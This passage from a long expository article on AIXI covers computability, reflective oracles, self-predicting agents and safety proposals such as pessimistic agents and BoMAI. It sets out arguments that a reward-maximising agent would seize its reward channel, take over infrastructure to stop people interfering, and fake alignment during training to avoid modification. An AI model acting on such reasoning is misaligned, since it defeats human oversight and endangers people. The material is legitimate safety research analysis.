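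Their proof supposes that some program computes AIXI. One could then build an environment that runs the program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment would be computable, so it would have a fixed weight in AIXI's mixture, say 1/1000. While AIXI acts as predicted, it receives 0 at every step and comes to expect almost no reward from continuing. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has not fallen, and doing something else is worth at least 1/1000. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so it must eventually do something the program did not predict, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI.

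AIXI's mixture contains only lower semicomputable environments, which rules out an environment that contains a second AIXI and reports its moves. If a program could eventually confirm AIXI's action for every history, one could compute AIXI by waiting for the confirmation, but AIXI is incomputable.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why giving the hypotheses more power doesn't solve the problem. Solomonoff's predictor must give an answer even when one of its hypotheses loops forever, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will stop. But a halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, not programs that use the oracle themselves. Adding those programs to the hypotheses would require a stronger oracle, and the predictor would again be more powerful than anything it can predict.

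The difficulty goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed how to defeat any computable predictor by always choosing the next bit to be the one it gives the lower probability. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) presents Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements, and generalises Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails.

For ordinary prediction this may hardly matter. An algorithm can predict Putnam's sequence by approximating the predictor the sequence is meant to defeat, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the algorithm's running time grows faster than any computable function. Ordinary environments are unlikely to contain anything that behaves like that. It matters more in games, where the opponent may be just as powerful as the agent.

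### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank problems by how uncomputable they are. Δ1 contains the computable problems, and Δ2 the limit-computable ones. Δ3 contains the problems that become limit-computable with a halting oracle, and Δ4 those that become limit-computable with a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter's bounds are as follows.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
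|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | at most Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI | at most Δ3 | at most Δ2 |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value | at most Δ4 | at most Δ3 |

Hutter's original definition counts only futures in which percepts never stop. An agent using it would choose a tiny reward over a reward of 1 if the environment ended after giving the larger one.

Exact AIXI is a level above its near-optimal versions because of ties between actions, which a near-optimal agent can settle either way.

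The lower bounds depend on how value is defined. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but they prove this only for the original definition of value. For the definition they recommend, they prove only that the exactly optimal policy is not limit-computable in some semicomputable environment. They don't extend that result to the universal mixture of environments, where they show that AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem for some choices of universal Turing machine.

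In *Open problems in AIXI agent foundations*, Wyeth places AIXI above Δ1 and no higher than Δ4 in the arithmetical hierarchy, and asks where exactly it lies. He asks the same about near-optimal versions, which he considers the realistic ones for studying embedded agents. He also asks whether a hardness result for one member of a class must carry over to the universal mixture. If it does, this might close the gap in Leike and Hutter's results.

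Two pieces of work from 2026 help with the foundations but leave AIXI's exact level open. In June, Wyeth introduced *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, a paper with Hutter that extends the classification to functions of real numbers. It helps determine how computability changes when one combines Solomonoff's predictions using sums and products, as a value function does. Wyeth said the project had taken him "down some rabbit holes" and that he would focus more tightly on safety in future.

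In August he posted *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, based on work with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter. It concerns a mixture of all computable predictors whose probabilities add up to one. Nobody can list exactly the programs that compute such predictors, and Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that no mixture of them is limit-computable. Wyeth's proof converts every program into a proper predictor:

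- It treats the program's outputs as a growing list of constraints on the probabilities of various strings.
- It stops adding constraints if the program gets stuck or contradicts itself.
- It fills in whatever the constraints leave open by a fixed rule.

A program that already computes a proper predictor keeps producing constraints, and the conversion leaves it unchanged. A faulty program produces only finitely many constraints, which the fixed rule turns into a computable predictor. Both the conversion and the mixture are limit-computable.

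This mixture has no semimeasure loss, which would simplify the mathematics of AIXI. It also weakens the claim that Solomonoff's universal distribution is the only natural choice, although that distribution still predicts some sequences better. The mixture doesn't include AIXI among its hypotheses. Putnam's argument shows that no limit-computable predictor can match all the others.

### Reflective oracles

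Researchers at MIRI avoided this problem by weakening the oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then output 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q is ½ and the oracle has to answer at random,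 with yes and no equally likely. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning shows that the oracle has to answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

The oracle also handles programs that get stuck without producing an output. It divides the missing probability among the possible outputs in some way and keeps all its answers consistent with that division, so every program's output probabilities add up to one.

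Leike and colleagues showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm assigns rough answers to the first few questions, runs the programs involved for a few steps, and checks the answers for consistency. It then refines the answers and adds more questions, backtracking whenever it reaches a dead end. It backtracks to each stage only finitely many times, so the answers converge. No reflective oracle is computable, but none can solve the halting problem, because the random answers hide the necessary information.

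To build a reflective AIXI, one gives both the agent and its hypotheses access to the same oracle. Suppose the agent can go left or right after history h. It writes a program that outputs "left" with probability

½ · [V(h, left) − V(h, right) + 1]

and asks whether this probability is greater than ½. If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.4, the probability is 0.6 and the oracle answers yes. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. The ties that make exact AIXI so hard to compute are now easy to handle. The optimal agent is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the same class as its hypotheses.

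Many different oracles satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle, however. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then does what the oracle predicts. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, answer no every time, or choose between them with a fair coin. Different oracles can therefore predict different behaviour from the same program, and two agents can rely on their predictions of each other only if they use the same oracle.

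### The grain of truth problem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own policy. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by doing so. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game will learn to approach a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive weight to how the others actually behave.

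It is hard to find a large class of policies that contains its own best responses. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. They get ¾ each if both cooperate and ¼ each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each believes that the other will cooperate until a certain step, or until somebody defects, and then defect from then on. The best response is a policy of the same kind, which defects just before the opponent probably would, so this class contains its own best responses. But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. For more than twenty years, nobody found a large class that avoids this problem.

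Policies with access to a shared reflective oracle form such a class. It contains every computable policy and the best responses to suitable beliefs about the class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with a suitable prior over this class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game they know. With probability one, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

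In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

Some earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar's theorem requires that for every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always chooses actions the random policy takes with reasonable probability. Wyeth and colleagues' class violates this condition because it includes a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program would do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic program differs from it at some step.

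Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered matching pennies with small random changes to the payoffs. The two choices then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players don't randomise and can't both predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class excludes arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the two values are exactly equal.

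That answer is mathematically sound, but much of the coordination comes from the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify assuming that all players share one. They find the assumption more plausible for members of a common culture, parts of a single mind, or an agent predicting itself. It is not obvious that two AI systems from rival developers would share an oracle.

If the players don't know the game, Bayesian players may never learn enough to reach an equilibrium, because they avoid actions they believe are dangerous. Thompson sampling adds exploration by having the agent pick an environment at random according to its current beliefs, act optimally for that environment for a while, and then pick again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response converges to one in any computable game. The players don't need to know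 at the start that other players exist. But as with BayesExp, a player may have fallen into a trap by then.

The 2016 paper had already proved this result for unknown games and shown that limit-computable policies can achieve it. Wyeth and colleagues add a full proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games, which the earlier paper had only suggested. They also drop its claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, extend reflective oracles to more than two symbols, and apply them to agents that predict themselves.

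### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of planning them as AIXI does. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might follow. For each available action, it calculates the reward it expects if it takes that action now and then behaves as its policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, updates both mixtures and repeats. This resembles how some practical systems train a network on the results of a computationally intensive search so that they need less search later.

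*Self-Predictive Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2023) introduced Self-AIXI and argued that its behaviour converges to AIXI's. The argument relies on the assumption that the agent's real policy is among those it considers, but the paper gave no class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that policies with access to a reflective oracle form such a class.

Another assumption remains. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) calls it inscrutable, says that it essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example of how it can fail. An agent on an island would like to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.3, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives it only a 20 per cent chance of swimming after it jumps, jumping is worth 0.2, so the agent stays put and never finds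 out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and swim, and would take for granted that it will carry out the plan.

AIXI assumes that it will act as it plans to, which is a mistake when something can interfere with it. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

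The same post proposes an agent that can learn to stay out. It predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, as joint AIXI does, but its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. It looks only one step ahead and takes the action that leads it to expect the most reward. Wyeth calls the approach "action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective oracle Solomonoff induction", or self-reflective AIXI for short. Wyeth and Hutter had found that joint AIXI may never learn to predict percepts correctly, because its own actions are too hard for its hypotheses to compute. With the oracle, the agent's policy is among the hypotheses and the usual convergence theorems apply.

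The robot can therefore learn that it tends to misbehave after entering certain rooms, and assign a lower value to entering them. But if the hardware always swaps two actions, self-reflective AIXI keeps selecting the action it wants and getting the other, whereas the agent that recomputes its past choices would learn to compensate. Wyeth considers this failure acceptable, since a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to take when it has control.

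An agent with a reflective oracle can keep separate mixtures for itself and its environment or a single joint one. The choice makes little difference, since Wyeth shows that the probabilities of any history under the two options differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate mixtures can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and one that starts with a joint mixture can learn that it isn't.

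Wyeth also tried to prove that self-trust is enough for good decisions, meaning that an agent nearly certain of the true environment and of its own policy will act almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't expect to take.

The island example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure of a correct account of the world and of itself, in which it stays. Jumping contradicts that account, so what the agent expects after a jump depends only on the remaining 1 per cent of its beliefs. If it expects to sink, it stays, and the account is correct. But an account in which it jumps and swims could also have been correct. Which account is correct may depend on the oracle. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair it.

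In December 2025 Wyeth shared *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper in which other researchers independently arrived at a joint distribution over actions and percepts that contains a grain of truth. The paper also analyses the decision rule that Wyeth had proposed. He places its main construction roughly halfway between reflective oracles and logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

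### What unlimited computation leaves out

None of these agents ever runs short of computing power. Demski's scratchpad problem shows why this matters. A person multiplying two long numbers writes down intermediate results or uses a calculator. AIXI already has the answer, so it gains nothing from doing either, and a theory of AIXI doesn't explain why a real agent would want a scratchpad or a calculator.

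Demski changed Wyeth's mind about whether the theory of AIXI could directly address bounded rationality. In July 2025 Wyeth wrote that he no longer believed it could, though he still thinks studying approximations may help. He had tried to design an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but found little of interest to study when one agent had AIXI's computing power.

Wyeth replies that MIRI set a very high standard, because a full theory of bounded agents would describe the best program for any given machine, which would come close to solving AI. He asks instead how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act, since problems such as corrupted actions don't seem to depend on computational limits.

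Wyeth sees a risk that this question has no definite answer. Every agent inside a computable universe has limited computation, so an agent with unlimited computation makes sense only as a limit of bounded agents. That limit may depend on how fast the agent's computing power grows compared with its environment's. Until someone shows that it doesn't, results about unlimited agents are a weak guide to real agents.

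A similar problem arises in Soares's games in which an agent's calculations produce heat and make it lose a reward. Wyeth replies that an AIXI approximation that controls which computations it runs will learn how they affect its surroundings. That is plausible if the agent can practise, but it doesn't settle how an agent should decide what is worth computing, which is the question Demski raised.

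Self-improvement is harder still. Soares and Fallenstein included Vingean reflection among MIRI's main problems. This is the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor that is too intelligent for it to predict in detail. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others that are about as intelligent as themselves, or less so, but the oracles don't solve Vingean reflection.

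Wyeth replies in the 2024 list that an aligned superintelligence could work out safe self-improvement for itself. He thinks the subject matters mainly to the "lost MIRI dream" of quickly building a friendly AI from pure mathematics before anyone else builds one with massive computation. His 2026 argument about gradual improvement through software engineering would also make a theory of self-rewriting agents less urgent.

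The first reply helps only if alignment succeeds before self-improvement begins. If imperfectly aligned AI systems help build their successors, people need a way to check that each new system's goals are acceptable. Gradual improvement would give them more time, but the theory of AIXI doesn't yet specify what to check.

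## Can AIXI be given other goals and made safer?

### Why a reward maximiser would seize its reward

AIXI's only goal is reward, a number it receives in each percept. People usually send that number to tell the agent that they like what it has done. Suppose a household robot runs a close approximation of AIXI, and its owner inspects the house every evening and types in a score between 0 and 1. The robot could explain its scores as a measure of how clean the house is, or as whatever number arrives in a certain memory cell. Both explanations make the same predictions as long as the owner types honest scores.

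The robot can test the two explanations by leaving the kitchen dirty one day and putting a 1 in the memory cell. It will then observe a reward of 1, because it reads its reward from that cell. This refutes the first explanation, and no experiment could have refuted the second. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, conclude that such an agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward. The robot's best plan is then to keep a 1 in the cell for as long as possible, and its owner threatens that plan.

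Michael Cohen, who has spent most of his career on the safety of AIXI-like agents, thinks a sufficiently advanced agent would remove the threat by taking over the infrastructure people need to stop it, and that everyone would die. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its surroundings.
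2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large initial bias against the memory-cell explanation.
4. Some experiment that separates the two explanations is cheap according to both.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

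AIXI satisfies the first two by definition. The third depends on its prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine. Cohen grants that the third would fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, since "reward comes from winning" is then far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. He expects it to hold for agents that do useful work in the real world. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes, because even a short experiment uses up much of that time.

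Cohen estimates the chance of catastrophe at 39 per cent or more. He assigns 48 per cent to institutions preventing the deployment of dangerous AI, 3 per cent to nobody being careless, and 10 per cent to at least one assumption failing in every dangerously advanced agent that careless developers run. These are personal estimates, and the total is no more reliable than they are. The argument about the memory cell doesn't depend on these estimates.

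Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already raised this worry in 2011, when they studied universal agents that could rewrite their own code, and others with a "delusion box" that let them feed themselves percepts of their choice. They argued that a reward maximiser would use the box but an agent seeking knowledge would not. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked whether capable agents will always find ways around their intended objectives. They distinguished tampering with the rule that computes the reward from feeding that rule false inputs. Cohen objects that their remedy for false inputs works only if the agent already knows its environment, so the agent's builders would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

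### Replacing reward with a utility function

One response is to give AIXI a different goal through a utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history and need not depend on reward. But some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts, so it is unclear how to average utility over complete histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that a semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the semimeasure loss at any point is the probability that the history ends there. This provides a way to integrate a utility function, which Wyeth had asked for in several of his open problems.

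An optimal policy may still not exist. Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing one step later is always worth more, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that the first n steps of a history determine its utility ever more closely as n grows. The button example violates this condition because a history with no press in the first million steps may be worth 0 or almost 1.

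For histories that end, the agent needs a further rule. It can treat the end as death and assign a utility to the finite history. Or it can treat the end as ignorance, on the view that the hypothesis has merely stopped making predictions while the world goes on. Wyeth and Hutter then use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function u and a semimeasure ν is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

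The term ν(u ≥ b) counts only the probability that ν definitely assigns to histories worth at least b. The result is a worst-case expectation, in which the agent values every history that breaks off as if it continued in the way that gives the lowest utility.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with a "perilous" environment. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment terminates first. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so an agent that always plays safe gets a value of 1. An agent that always takes the risk has probability 2^(-t) of receiving the t-th reward. If termination is death, its value is the sum of 2 · 2^(-t) · 2^(-t), or 2/3, so the agent should play safe.

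Under the ignorance reading, the environment stops making predictions after n rewards with probability 2^(-(n+1)). The worst continuation gives a reward of 1, the lowest possible, at every later step, which makes the whole history worth 2 − 2^(-n). Averaging over n gives 4/3, so the agent should now take the risk. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the value exceeds 2/3, but 4/3 follows from their definitions.

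| Rewards for safe and risky actions | Termination read as | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | either | 0 | 1/3 |

The choice reverses because the worst outcome the second agent considers possible is a reward of 1 per step, which is all it would get by playing safe. The last row subtracts 1 from every reward. This changes the choice of the agent that reads termination as death, because each step of life is now worth less, but not the other agent's choice. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that reading termination as death makes an agent suicidal if all its rewards are negative. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, and the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual value.

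The ignorance reading also makes values easier to compute. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, another program can approximate the value of the best policy from below by evaluating more and more policies and keeping the best result so far. Under the death reading, this generally fails if rewards can be negative. The gain is modest because near-optimal versions of AIXI were already limit-computable.

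Neither reading is strongly justified. Wyeth and Hutter know of no good argument that semimeasure loss tracks an agent's chance of dying, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### Goals about the world itself

A utility function over histories still depends on what the agent perceives. If the robot's utility depends on its camera showing a clean kitchen, a photograph of a clean kitchen is enough. Cohen adds that nobody could write a good utility function over histories, because the author would have to know what every string of actions and observations implied about the world.

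Wyeth therefore proposes giving the utility function a second input, the true environment. The agent doesn't know which environment is true, so it averages utility over its hypotheses. The photograph then adds no utility under any hypothesis in which the kitchen behind it is dirty. Wyeth expects this change would not make AIXI harder to compute, and asks for a proof.

He doubts that it can express everything people care about, since random events may affect people in the environment without affecting the agent's percepts. A related difficulty is how to define an environment. Two programs can give every sequence of percepts the same probability even though one simulates neighbours whom the robot never meets and the other doesn't. A utility function that takes the neighbours into account has to depend on the program's internal workings, and AIXI's theory offers no way to identify a person in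 them. One commenter suggested an agent that learns its utility function as it goes. Wyeth replied that a MIRI proposal along these lines mostly postponed the problem.

### Using a predictor that has no goals

Another group of problems on the list involves no artificial agent. In these problems, a person can query a good approximation of the universal distribution, which makes predictions but has no goals. Wyeth asks how much the person could achieve with a few queries, and how the answer changes if the predictor returns sample continuations instead of probabilities.

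The obvious method is to ask what percepts would follow from each of several plans and choose the plan with the best ones. But the person cares about the world, and may pick a plan whose percepts look good in most environments but whose real effects are bad. This would be accidental wireheading. Wyeth thinks a separate simulator for each environment would help, because the person could then examine more than the percepts, and he asks for a proof of this. He also asks whether the person could plan with a utility function that covers only the histories they can judge with confidence, though he suspects this is incoherent.

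A cruder method is to sample the agent's next action from the predictor, which is roughly how people build agents from large language models, after some fine-tuning. Wyeth presumes that this doesn't produce a competent agent by default, but he hasn't proved it. Estimating the value of each action, as Self-AIXI does, is more promising. Wyeth has also built a program that plans with a normalised approximation of the universal distribution and learns simple games, although there is no theorem explaining why it should. He acknowledges that a predictor without goals could still be dangerous if someone misused it.

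The predictor might also mislead a careful user. In Paul Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign, some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that people elsewhere base decisions on the universal prior, and try to influence it. They could make their program's output match the user's observations until an important decision, then give a false prediction that serves their own ends. If such programs are shorter than an accurate description of the user's situation, they dominate the prediction.

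In 2024 Wyeth thought malign hypotheses were unlikely to matter in practice and set them aside. By 2026 he was using them to explain how AIXI could go wrong, since a malign hypothesis with enough weight might discourage the exploration that would expose it. He now considers the theory's ability to express such failures an advantage. The argument about malign hypotheses depends on a comparison of description lengths that nobody has carried out, so it is unknown how much weight they would have.

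### An agent that assumes the worst

Wyeth (2026), in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, argues that the usual engineering approach of deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it stops working for very capable agents. Human preferences are too complex to write down, so a machine has to learn them by interacting with people. But a machine competent enough to do that could also interfere with its own correction. If it becomes competent before it learns to care about those preferences, people may not get another chance to fix it. Wyeth's remaining hope for safe reinforcement learning is mostly in agents that are cautious about anything they haven't tried.

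*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a pessimistic agent. The agent selects world models in order of their current weight, highest first, until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

Suppose β = 0.95 and there are three models with weights 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. The pessimistic agent keeps the first two. Its usual route is worth 0.6 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, while a new shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes the shortcut because its expected value is at least 0.72, compared with at most 0.60 for the usual route. The pessimistic agent takes the usual route because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0 for the shortcut.

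An agent like this would learn little by itself, so it has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under those models. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

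The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program with limited time and memory can recognise it from the history. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the initial weight of the true environment μ. To define c_E, imagine an environment that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. The ratio of its weight to that of μ is c_E. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps the imagined environment among its models, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0.

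Leike and Hutter used nearly the same device, a hell that follows any departure from a fixed policy, to show how a bad prior can paralyse AIXI, but here it protects people. Seizing the reward channel would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it, even if nobody has told the agent what tampering is. Cohen's argument doesn't apply to this agent, which violates the second assumption by refusing experiments that an ordinary rational agent would consider worthwhile.

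Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable for all but very simple classes of models, and that they have no bound on how long it takes to match its mentor. The required size of β is another difficulty. If each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, as in AIXI, an event that takes 100 bits to describe has a c_E of about 2^(-100). Even if the agent initially gives the true environment a probability of one half, the theorem guarantees 99 per cent safety only if the agent ignores no more than about 4 × 10^(-33) of its belief. Designers need some idea of how long the catastrophe's description is, though they don't have to write it. An agent that pessimistic would also take vastly many other imaginary disasters seriously, and might depend on its mentor for a very long time.

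The guarantee also doesn't cover what the mentor does, or what the agent does once the mentor has set a precedent. The agent doesn't simply imitate the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Cohen's other design, BoMAI ("boxed myopic AI"), avoids the fifth assumption instead. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which ends if the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from power over the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proves that, under its assumptions, BoMAI becomes unambitious and reaches human-level intelligence in the limit. The paper gives only informal reasons to think the agent is safe before then, and describes the design as impractical. Cohen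 expects few developers to accept the inconvenience of a sealed room unless the law requires it.

### Do trained systems want reward?

These arguments and designs assume an agent that pursues reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects that reward shapes a trained network's behaviour but need not become its goal. People, for example, learn partly from dopamine but mostly don't try to maximise it.

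Cohen answers with the example of an agent that is dropped into a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to form theories about what produces reward, test them, and act on the best one. An agent that has learned this strategy will consider using it elsewhere too. He says the comparison with people fails because many human desires, such as sexual attraction, are innate, so people aren't pure reinforcement learners.

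The example does show that a capable agent must be able to work out where reward comes from, but not that it wants reward for its own sake. Wyeth takes seriously the possibility that an agent with a different goal could collect reward during training to avoid being modified. He also worries that pursuing reward may stop making sense to the system once training ends, or that the system may have learned to want a substitute that matched reward until circumstances changed.

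Discussions with Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about hidden goals and substitutes. Training rewards a system for one thing across a huge range of tasks, and he suspects that a system able to generalise well enough to be dangerous would also generalise to pursuing reward. He asks why a change of date would break its goals but not its abilities. One answer is that false beliefs make an agent fail at whatever it wants, so experience tends to correct them, but experience doesn't correct goals in the same way. Wyeth remains unsure. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, he points out that a system that performs as well as a reward maximiser but wants something stranger is hardly more reassuring.

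A critic of AIXI Labs argues that developers use reward to signal what they want, and stop using it when it no longer works as a signal. In the problem AIXI solves, reward never had to convey anyone's intentions, so it isn't surprising that AIXI doesn't treat it as a sign of them. The critic argues that today's methods, pretraining followed by short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel, are popular because they convey intentions reasonably well. The critic thinks the right model is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer. The critic adds that people know their senses depend on physical hardware and still manage to learn what others want.

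Two months earlier, Wyeth had criticised assistance games for requiring a precise account of who the person is and how that person departs from perfect rationality. If the person is defined as "whoever controls this terminal", a machine can seize the terminal and become its own master. This is a serious problem for existing assistance games, but it doesn't answer the critic's point about what developers will build. Cohen's argument applies to agents that plan far ahead for reward, and the critic gives a reason to think that developers will move towards such agents only while the agents stay controllable. However, developers might not notice in time that the signal had stopped working.

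### AIXI Labs

On 22 July 2026 Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London. Its core team is Wyeth (executive director), Hutter (research director) and Aram Ebtekar (founding research scientist). Its funding comes from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving also supports Wyeth.

AIXI Labs has two main aims. The first is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, by developing a theory of learning that explains modern systems and makes surprising predictions that experiments confirm. If alignment is very hard, this might lead to an earlier pause in development. The second is to build practical versions of Cohen's conservative agents from language models, and then try to break them. The lab thinks the second aim could plausibly succeed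 only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. An organisation that sets out to strengthen a case might be slow to see evidence against it, but the founders say they will publish findings that point the other way.

The lab is a change of direction for Wyeth. In mid-2025 he put the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at under 50 per cent, but high enough that he began releasing safety research in rough form instead of waiting for journals. By the time of the announcement he thought it might arrive quite soon. He also admitted that his earlier view of the limits of language models had not predicted their progress well. He therefore decided to put direct safety work ahead of research driven by curiosity.

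Some readers of the announcement worried that a better theory of AIXI would help people build more powerful agents, which would be ruthless by design. One reader suggested a small test system in which a language model proposes the actions and writes the programs that define the reward. The lab already called roughly this idea MC-AIXI-LLM.

Members of the lab replied that they study AIXI variants to find safety measures for existing kinds of systems, and that they would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI. They conceded that the worry has some basis, since people who had thought a lot about AIXI or agent foundations arguably played key roles at the leading AI companies, and a startup called Q Labs is openly trying to create AIXI. Their main defence is that engineers usually develop new capabilities before anyone can explain them, so theory has more to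 add to safety than to capabilities. This argument is more convincing for the lab's proofs than for its prototypes, since a cautious agent that worked well would also show others how to build a less cautious one.
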